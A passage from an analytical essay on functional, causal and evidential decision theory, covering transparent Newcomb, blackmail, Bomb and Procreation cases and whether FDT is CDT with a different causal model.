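The predictor in transparent Newcomb predicts how the agent will respond to a full box. Some versions of the problem specify only that the predictor fills the box if she expects the agent to take one box. MacDermott and colleagues show why this description is inadequate. An agent could follow the rule "take one box if and only if the million isn't there". If the predictor fills the box, the agent takes both, and if she leaves it empty, the agent takes one. Both predictions are wrong, so nobody could predict this agent with 99% accuracy.

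An agent with the opposite rule, who takes one box when the million is there and both when it isn't, makes either prediction come true. The description of the problem then doesn't determine whether she gets $1,000,000 or $1,000.

One philosopher's solution was to forbid agents from following rules that defeat the predictor. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to make every accurate prediction depend on the agent's decision rule rather than her decision. Otherwise her decision influences the prediction, which influences what she sees, which influences her decision, and a graph without loops cannot represent this. Predicting how she would respond to one particular observation avoids the loop. With this kind of prediction, if the agent who tried to defeat the predictor plays the game, the predictor foresees that she would take both boxes on seeing a full one, so it leaves the box empty. She takes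 the empty box and gets nothing, but the prediction was still correct because it was about her response to a full box.

### Acting as one would have committed to act

A causal or evidential agent who was told about transparent Newcomb in advance would commit to taking one box. She would expect $990,010 with the commitment, which would still let her take both boxes if the second were empty, and $11,000 without it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to make such a commitment, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had made it. A functional agent takes one box without a contract or advance notice.

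Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the second box is full. If the predictor foresees the blindfold, she faces the original Newcomb problem and takes one box, which is worth $979,000 more to her than looking and taking both. They find it alarming that a rational agent should expect free, accurate information to make her poorer. A functional agent has no use for the blindfold, because she takes one box whether or not she can see what is inside.

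The argument from precommitment has a gap, however, because a contract changes what an agent can do later, or what it costs her, while wishing she had signed one doesn't. MacAskill therefore separates the question of which act is right from the question of what sort of person it is best to be. On his approach, which he calls global CDT, a causal decision theorist can say that refusing to pay the driver is right, and that it is still better to be someone who would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares want one theory to answer both questions, because a driver who reads people well responds to what they will actually do.

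The two questions come apart most clearly when a predictor makes a mistake. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to publish a secret, which would cost each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts a program that she can't stop without the payment, and she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. She wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1,000, and a policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a functional agent who receives the threat refuses, even though she now knows that the blackmailer misjudged her and that refusing will cost her the full $1,000,000. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and she would pay. (They print 0.011%, but at that rate refusing would cost only $110.)

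Schwarz calls such advice insane. In his example the victim can escape ruin for $1, and he stipulates that she will never be in a similar situation again, so her refusal can't deter anyone. She can't avoid the blackmail, because it has already happened. He grants that neither he nor functional decision theorists can prove their judgements from neutral premises.

He also suggests that an agent's designer can get the benefits by keeping CDT and giving the agent different desires. An agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than submit, so blackmailers who know this will leave it alone. A hitchhiker who hates breaking promises will pay the driver. This works in many everyday cases, but it changes what the agent wants, whereas FDT was supposed to help an agent get what it already wants.

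### A bomb in plain sight

MacAskill describes a case with higher stakes, which he calls Bomb. The agent must take one of two open boxes. She can see a bomb in the left box, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left box only if the simulated agent took the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that the prediction was "right". The agent is the only person left in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her again.

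Under CDT and EDT, the agent pays the $100. Under FDT, she takes the left box, because if her output is "left", the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and placed no bomb, so her chance of burning to death is one in a trillion trillion. If her output is "right", she loses $100. "Left" is therefore better unless she would pay more than about 10²⁶ dollars to avoid burning to death. MacAskill thinks taking the left box violates a basic constraint he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each of her options will bring her should take the best one.

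MacAskill's description doesn't specify what the simulation saw. A commenter on his note points out that if it saw a left box without a bomb, it would have taken that box. An agent who then finds a bomb knows that the predictor has made a mistake, and the predictor wasn't predicting her response to a visible bomb. An updateless agent can therefore pay the $100 and live. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) restores the conflict by specifying that the predictor predicts what the agent will choose on seeing a bomb in the left box.

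If the simulation did see a bomb, the agent may not know whether she is the person or the simulation. The same commenter observes that a selfish agent could still have a reason to choose the right-hand box. If she is the simulation, it will end no matter which box she picks, and if she is the person, the left-hand box kills her. But the updateless theory the commenter has in mind uses a utility function over histories of the world, with no marker for which person in the history is "me", so the agent cares about all her copies equally. People's actual values may include this kind of selfishness, which makes this a limitation in a theory meant for people.

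Demski defends the choice of "left" by asking how agents get into the situation. Of a trillion trillion agents disposed to take the left box on seeing a bomb, about one will ever see it. The others take an empty box and save $100. Demski compares the unlucky one to a gambler who lost a bet at overwhelmingly favourable odds and now complains that it was unwise. He thinks a decision problem should always come with a way of predictably putting agents into it, and that a theory should be judged on everything that can happen to those agents.

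This does show that the disposition is a good one to have. But the gambler has no choice left to make when he learns that he has lost, whereas the agent facing the bomb can still pay $100 and live. Demski replies by evaluating her response with the probabilities from before she looked, which Guaranteed Payoffs rules out. The rarity of the situation therefore reduces the expected loss from following FDT, but it doesn't give someone who can see the bomb a reason to take it. Schwarz would rather test a theory on a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how agents got into them, and he thinks selfish causal agents generally do better on that test. He admits that he can't prove it is the better test.

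### A choice on which one's own existence depends

In Schwarz's Procreation case, the agent's observation that she exists conflicts with the hypothetical. She is deciding whether to have children, which she knows would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't have children", she might never have been born. She would rather live miserably than not exist, so under FDT she has children.

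Suppose that not existing is worth 0 to her, a miserable life 2 and a childless life 10. Let d be the probability that her father's decision depended on the same output as hers, and suppose that otherwise he would have had her anyway. Having children is then worth 2 and staying childless is worth (1 − d) × 10, so she has children if d is above 0.8. A causal agent holds her father's decision fixed, so she stays childless and gets 10 instead of 2.

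A commenter on *On Functional Decision Theory* argues that the case is impossible if every generation's choice must match, because the father's reasons would depend on the grandfather's decision, and so on without end. Schwarz replies that he meant only a significant probability of a match. The commenter also claims that FDT still does better under that weaker assumption, because it makes the agent's existence more likely.

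That claim depends on comparing people who exist with people who don't. In Bomb, a defender of FDT can point to all the agents who saved $100. In Procreation, everyone who faces the choice already exists, and those who have children are worse off for it. Schwarz says he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which functional agents do better here. The argument from precommitment doesn't help either, because the agent couldn't have committed herself to anything before her father decided. A functional decision theorist could deny that father and daughter receive the same input, since each decides about their own life. This would remove the link between their choices, but it requires a narrower definition of "the same computation" than the one used when a functional agent cooperates with someone merely similar to her.

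## Telling a different decision rule from a different model of the world

When a CDT agent and an FDT agent disagree about Newcomb's problem, they may be following different rules or applying the same rule to different models of the situation. If the rule is the same, FDT is just CDT with a richer model, and a causal decision theorist could adopt it by adding a variable to her graph.

### What a rule needs from a model

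For this comparison, a decision theory is a rule that takes a world model M and a utility function U and returns a choice. Two agents follow the same theory if they would make the same choice whenever they had the same M and U.

The rule is hard to separate from the model M because each rule also determines what M has to contain. CDT needs a graph of causes, while FDT needs a graph that includes the outputs of computations. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that the theories differ both in the model and in how the agent constructs hypotheticals from it.

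The distinction between a decision rule and a model of the world is more useful if the rule specifies how to construct the hypotheticals than if the model M already contains them. M then contains only what the agent believes about the world, including what depends on what. Yudkowsky and Soares allow a hypothetical to be as simple as a table that gives the probability of each outcome. If M already contained such a table for every option, EDT, CDT and FDT would share the rule "take the option with the highest expected utility" and differ only in their tables. There would be a single decision theory, but people would still disagree about how to fill in the tables.

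As Yudkowsky and Soares explain it, a theorem James Joyce proved in 1999 shows that an agent whose preferences and judgements of likelihood satisfy certain axioms will maximise expected utility, subject to some constraints on what she thinks would follow from each action. The theorem leaves those constraints open, which is the basis for Joyce's view that the decision theories disagree only about the "epistemic perspective" from which an agent should assess her actions. Yudkowsky and Soares add that FDT also fits the theorem, with the further constraint that hypotheticals must respect logical dependence, and they call FDT a cousin of CDT. But the theorem can't show that FDT is merely a version of CDT, because it also covers EDT, and the same argument would make CDT a version of EDT.

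### Giving every agent the same graph

A small graph of Newcomb's problem lets us vary the rule and the model separately. Its variables are the agent's computation C, her act A, the prediction S and her utility U. Arrows run from C to A and S, and from A and S to U. The act always follows the computation, and the prediction matches the computation 99% of the time.

Suppose that every agent has this graph, including the causal one. Let c be the probability that C outputs "one box". The probability that the predictor expects one box is then 0.99c + 0.01(1 − c) = 0.01 + 0.98c, and the options are worth

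| The agent | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on A | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Sets A | $10,000 + $980,000c | $11,000 + $980,000c |
| Sets C | $990,000 | $11,000 |

When a causal agent sets A, she cuts the arrow from C to A. This leaves the prediction unchanged, so taking both boxes earns her $1,000 more for every c. An agent who sets C also changes the prediction, so she takes one box. Adding C to a causal agent's model therefore doesn't change her choice. MacDermott and colleagues reach the same conclusion about adding a variable for the agent's decision rule.

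A causal agent who includes her decision process in her model will still take both boxes, because she sets a variable downstream of that process. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, a causal agent's model leaves the agent "outside" the environment, whereas a functional agent's model includes her decision process. Causal modellers often do leave the process out, but this omission doesn't explain how the theories differ.

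A reader of *Decision theory* asked whether its three agents, who respectively set their action, their physical make-up and their algorithm's output, share a graph. The answer in the comments was that their graphs differ, but that the only necessary difference between the agents is the variable they set. Another comment suggested combining the graphs with an arrow from the algorithm to the agent's make-up and another from the make-up to her action. To cover the distant stranger Clippy, the algorithm also needs an arrow to Clippy's make-up. The three agents make the same choices with this combined graph as they did before.

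The choice of variable is also separate from the choice between conditioning and intervening. In the small graph no arrows point into C, so conditioning on C gives the same values as setting it. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some functional decision theorists hope for an "evidential version" of FDT, in which the agent conditions on the output of her decision function. Nobody can yet define the required probabilities for outputs the function doesn't produce.

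### Keeping the rule and changing the arrows

Now hold each rule fixed and change what the prediction depends on:

| Arrow into the prediction | Agent who sets A | Agent who sets C |
|---|---|---|
| From C | Both boxes | One box |
| From A | One box | One box |
| From neither | Both boxes | Both boxes |

If there were an arrow from A to the prediction, the act itself would influence the prediction, and even a causal agent would take one box. If neither the act nor the decision function influences the prediction, as when the predictor looks at coloured dots on people's foreheads, a functional agent takes both boxes. Similarly, in the smoking example from *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, only smoking depends on the decision function, so setting the function's output gives the same result as setting the act.

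An observer can't identify an agent's decision rule from her choice alone. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem may be following FDT, or she may be following CDT and believe in backward causation. To tell which, the observer has to know whether she believes her choice causes the prediction.

The evidential rule uses no arrows, but its advice varies just as much with the agent's probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares's evidential agent, Eve, can't condition on an action that she is certain she won't take. She therefore does whatever she is certain beforehand that she will do, whether that is taking one box or both. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Wolfgang Spohn with observing that sufficiently extreme prior probabilities can make such an agent do anything. They also suggest reading a later form of Ellery Eells's tickle defence as constructing Eve's probabilities so that her probability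 of taking one box falls to zero. On that reading, the evidential agent takes both boxes because Eells changed her model, while her rule stayed the same.

### Calling the computation "the act"

If we attach the label "Act" to C in the causal formula, E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x), the formula stays the same but now recommends taking one box. This is the strongest argument that FDT is CDT applied to a different model.

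Relabelling a variable doesn't make it an act, though. The formula stays causal only if C is something the agent does and the arrows out of C represent causes and effects. If C is an event in her brain before the prediction, the arrows can be causal, but it is doubtful that the event is still up to her. If C is the output of a mathematical function, a functional decision theorist will say that it is up to her, but the arrow from C to the prediction is no longer causal in Pearl's sense. FDT gets the same recommendation by openly using a graph that represents more than causes.

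### Spohn's case for one-boxing

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) makes the physical version of this move and argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but came to find the usual excuse, that the predictor rewards irrationality, "self-pitying".

His clearest example is the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain-reading device checks your intention, and you get the money whether or not you later drink. You know now that you will have no reason to drink at noon, so it seems you can't sincerely intend to.

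Spohn uses separate variables for an action and the decision that produces it. If you decide only at noon, your decision affects whether you drink but not the device's midnight reading, so you should decide not to drink. If you decide before midnight, your decision is a common cause of the reading and the drinking. You should then decide to drink, because the $10,000 outweighs a few hours of illness, and at noon you carry out the decision without reconsidering it.

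Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. In Eells's graph, an unknown factor influences both the prediction and the agent's decision, and the decision causes the act. An agent who knows her own decision learns nothing further about that factor from her act, so she takes both boxes. In Spohn's graph, the decision itself is the common cause of the act and the prediction. Her decision to take one box makes it likely that the predictor fills it, and every arrow in the graph is an ordinary causal one.

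Spohn also explains how his graph relates to the usual one, which has no variable for the decision. Removing that variable leaves the act and the prediction correlated, so the graph needs an arrow between them to represent the correlation. The ordinary causal rule cuts every arrow into the act, so it would remove an arrow from the prediction to the act, and with it the information about the common cause. Spohn therefore draws the arrow from the act to the prediction, even though the prediction came earlier. He calls it a "shadow arrow" and denies that it represents backward causation.

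Spohn thinks this is still CDT because he ignores correlations that don't come from the decision itself. He compares three cases. If smoking causes cancer, you should refrain. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, you should smoke. If the desire to smoke causes cancer by a route other than smoking, you should get rid of the desire and refrain. He adds that taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem can't define CDT, since Eells's agent takes two boxes and people classify Eells's theory as evidential.

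Spohn's argument that the theory is causal is reasonable, but it depends on a claim about when the agent commits to taking one box. He says she may have been committed all along, simply by being rational, and that she discovers the commitment by deliberating. Most people instead imagine her making up her mind in front of the boxes, after the predictor has left. Spohn compares her commitment to your belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you held before anyone asked. He admits that being committed to something you have never considered sounds strange, and that this may be the weak part of his account.

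The agent may also reconsider once she is in front of the boxes. She would then be making a new decision that the prediction doesn't depend on, so under the causal rule she should take both. Spohn answers that being decided includes refusing to reconsider, and that an agent who foresees a second decision about the same act hasn't really made the first. That describes what having a commitment is like, but it gives an agent who finds herself reconsidering no reason to stop.

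Spohn's decision variable works much like the make-up variable in *Decision theory*, which is set at the time of the brain scan. Neither gives the agent a reason to cooperate with a twin it cannot causally influence.

### Links that an intervention leaves in place

Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, replies to Spohn with another way to reach one-boxing. He keeps Pearl's causal graphs and adds links for non-causal knowledge, which he calls epistemic contours. He considers the result more intuitive than Spohn's and closer to Nozick's story.

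In his dissertation, Poellinger works out how interventions affect such links. Suppose a variable X₂ has causal arrows to X₁ and X₃, and an epistemic contour links X₁ and X₃, so that anyone who knows the value of one can calculate the value of the other. If you set X₃ and cut only the arrow into X₃, then X₂ still determines X₁, and the link from X₁ may require a value for X₃ other than the one you set. To avoid the contradiction, you have to cut the arrow from X₂ to X₁ as well and calculate X₁ from X₃. So setting one variable cuts the causal arrows into it and into every variable linked to it, and fixes all their values.

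If we link the act to the prediction in this way, setting the act to "one box" also sets the prediction to "one box". The agent still sets her act, as a causal agent does, but the intervention leaves the link intact. Poellinger's rules also forbid setting two linked variables to values that don't match. The dominance argument for taking two boxes compares the acts while holding the prediction fixed, so it requires hypotheticals in which the act and the prediction disagree, and the agent can't construct these when the two are linked.

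This would also work for a distant twin, because a link doesn't have to follow any physical influence. But the dissertation defines links as exact one-to-one correspondences, which suit a perfect predictor or a perfect copy. A predictor who is right 99% of the time would need an additional variable for her errors. The modeller also has to decide which correlations to represent as links. If she linked smoking to the lesion, setting "refrain" would remove the lesion in the model, and the agent would give up smoking without any benefit. Poellinger's method thus leaves the modeller with the same choice as a functional decision theorist who draws an arrow from a decision function to a prediction.

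### Two graphs for the twins

MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as CDT with two changes. The agent chooses a decision rule rather than an act, and her model follows logical dependence rather than physical causation. The twin prisoner's dilemma shows why the first change isn't enough without the second.

A causal model has to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. An informal description of the variable usually makes both clear. But the variable "my policy" is ambiguous if a twin runs the same source code. Intervening on it could mean changing how the code compiles on the agent's own machine, or changing how it compiles everywhere.

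In the physical graph, arrows run from the shared source code to the agent's policy and her twin's, and from each policy to its owner's decision. Setting the agent's policy changes her decision but not the twin's, so she defects. In the graph that MacDermott and colleagues call logical-causal, an arrow runs from the agent's policy to the twin's, so setting hers changes both decisions and she cooperates. The twin could draw that arrow in the opposite direction. MacDermott and colleagues mention mutual causation as an alternative, but prefer to model the situation from one agent's point of view.

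Their taxonomy has six theories. They call a theory "updateful" if it isn't updateless. In the table below, D stands for her decision, R for her decision rule and Obs for her observations:

| Theory | Takes the expected utility given | Model | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | D and Obs | Probabilities | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | do(D) and Obs | Physical causes | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
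| Updateful FDT | do(D) and Obs | Logical causes | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | R | Probabilities | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | do(R) | Physical causes | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | do(R) | Logical causes | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In this table, FDT and updateless CDT have the same formula and differ only in their models, so if "CDT" means updateless CDT, FDT is CDT with a different model. Ordinary CDT also differs from FDT in its formula, because it sets the decision and keeps the observations. The twin case distinguishes FDT from updateless CDT, but the Newcomb columns can't, because both theories take one box there.

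Ordinary CDT and updateful FDT also share a formula. MacDermott and colleagues get a model for updateful FDT by reversing the arrow between the rule and the decision, so that setting the decision changes the rule and whatever depends on it. They know of no earlier version of this theory but see some similarity to Spohn's. In both theories, setting something the agent does now changes an earlier prediction.

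Two theories can share a formula but differ in what the agent must suppose. An experimenter could build a model for updateless CDT by randomly assigning decision rules to agents and recording how well the agents do, but no similar experiment yet gives logical interventions a meaning.

### What the agent takes herself to be

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, classifies the theories differently in a 2021 conversation published as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. As MacDermott and colleagues describe his scheme, a theory can be evidential or causal, updateful or updateless, and can have a physical or an algorithmic "agent ontology". An agent with a physical ontology chooses only for herself, here and now, while one with an algorithmic ontology chooses for all agents like her in situations like hers.

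These distinctions allow eight combinations. MacDermott and colleagues reduce them to six because they think ontology makes no difference to an evidential agent. In their view, evidence about what such an agent decides here and now is also evidence about what similar agents decide, and vice versa. They then treat the remaining difference between physical and algorithmic agents as one between two notions of causation.

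One theory doesn't quite fit this tidier classification. MacDermott and colleagues describe Wei Dai's updateless decision theory as evidential and algorithmic in intention, yet it seems to give a different answer from updateless EDT in the smoking lesion problem. If ontology made no difference to evidential theories, the two should give the same answer. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to reclassify Dai's theory as logical-causal, and note that the comparison is difficult because neither his theory nor FDT has been fully formalized.

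Keeping ontology separate also shows where many readers get stuck. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* argues that influencing a distant copy seems magical because of a "faulty framing", in which "you" refers to one physical instance of your algorithm. A reader who accepts this changes her view of what she is, but may keep all her beliefs about how physical events cause one another.

Garrabrant also doubts that Pearl's graphs are the right tool for this. In the AXRP podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), he says his main complaint is that they handle abstraction badly. His example is one agent simulating another, where a modeller wants to put several copies of the same thing into one graph. Similarly, in the twin graphs the modeller has to decide whether the two policies are separate variables or one variable that appears twice. If Garrabrant is right, some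 of the difficulty in separating rules from models may come from the graphs.

### One garden and two controls

Causal decision theorists disagree about how to read "if I did this". According to Gallow, Skyrms distrusted ordinary English conditionals because he found them ambiguous, so he stipulated that his own conditionals hold fixed everything except the choice and what it causally influences. Later versions of causal decision theory that use graphs do the same. Joyce, by contrast, describes evaluating an act as asking what would happen if the agent did it.

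Whether FDT counts as a version of CDT depends on what makes a theory causal. A functional agent also asks what would happen if she chose differently, so FDT would count if CDT allowed any way of answering that question. Under Skyrms's stipulation it doesn't count, because the functional agent lets a distant twin's choice vary even though she has no causal influence on it. Most causal decision theorists would insist on something like this stipulation, because without it the word "causal" would rule out very few theories.

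Another view is that we use do(A) and do(C) to answer different questions, and that both answers can be correct. Suppose the same timer runs the front-lawn and back-lawn sprinklers. Whether the back lawn would get water if the front sprinkler were off depends on how the caretaker turns it off. If she switches it off by remote control, the back lawn still gets water. If she resets the timer, it doesn't. Both answers follow from the same causal graph. She should use the first answer if she has only the remote control, and the second if she has only the timer.

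In Newcomb's problem, a causal and a functional agent can both accept that people who suddenly override their own decision process and take both boxes gain $1,000, and that agents whose process outputs "one box" usually find a million dollars. They still disagree about which of these facts a deliberating agent should use to choose. Schwarz's conclusion that FDT concerns what would happen if FDT gave a certain output fits this reading well.

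The person in the garden can find out what she controls by trying the remote control and the timer. An agent has no comparable way to test whether her option is the act or the output of her deliberation. A causal decision theorist holds that the agent controls one body at one time. A functional decision theorist holds that she can't change her act by deliberating without also changing the deliberation's output wherever else somebody computes or predicts it. This disagreement is about the decision rule, because it persists after both sides have accepted the same graph.

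### False models and bad rules

An agent can also lose money because her model is false, and such a loss is weak evidence about her decision rule. Yudkowsky and Soares evaluate agents only when their models accurately describe the problem. They remark that we wouldn't learn much about an agent's skill at making decisions if she thought she was playing checkers when she was playing chess.

The smoking lesion problem gives an evidential agent a false belief about her chance of cancer. Suppose a fifth of the population has the lesion, and a survey finds it in all smokers and in no one else. Eve, who follows EDT, reads the survey and refrains from smoking, expecting a 99% chance of avoiding cancer. But the people in the survey didn't decide as she does. In a population of evidential agents with her beliefs and aims, everyone refrains, including the fifth who have the lesion. Smoking isn't correlated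 with the lesion among them, and their chance of avoiding cancer is only 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794.

An accurate model would also change Eve's choice, because her original mistake was to apply other people's statistics to herself. If a few people in her population smoked by accident, and the accidents had nothing to do with the lesion, a fifth of the accidental smokers would have it too. Smoking would then be worth $794,000 + $1,000 = $795,000 and refraining $794,000, so she would choose to smoke if she conditioned on each option.

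Paying in XOR blackmail is harder to blame on a wrong model of the world. An evidential agent who pays correctly believes that her house is sound if she pays, even in a population where everyone follows EDT. Her model is accurate, but she still loses $1,000, and paying has no effect on the termites. Anyone who thinks that paying is a mistake has to object to conditioning itself as a way to evaluate actions.

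The causal agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't have a false belief either. With c at zero in her model, she expects $11,000, which is what agents like her receive on average. Yudkowsky and Soares object to the hypothetical she uses to evaluate taking one box, not to her beliefs. No discovery about the boxes would make her revise that hypothetical, so FDT's defenders can't win the argument by correcting her facts.

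An agent who follows functional decision theory can also have a false model of the world. If she draws an arrow from her decision function to a prediction that really depends on a coloured dot, she takes one box, gives up $1,000 and gains nothing. A critic should then blame the arrow rather than the decision rule. But a defender of the theory who dislikes a result can sometimes redraw the logical arrows, as in the case of the button that kills psychopaths. A fair comparison would require both sides to agree on the arrows before working out which agent ends up richer, and they have little besides intuition for deciding where the logical arrows belong.
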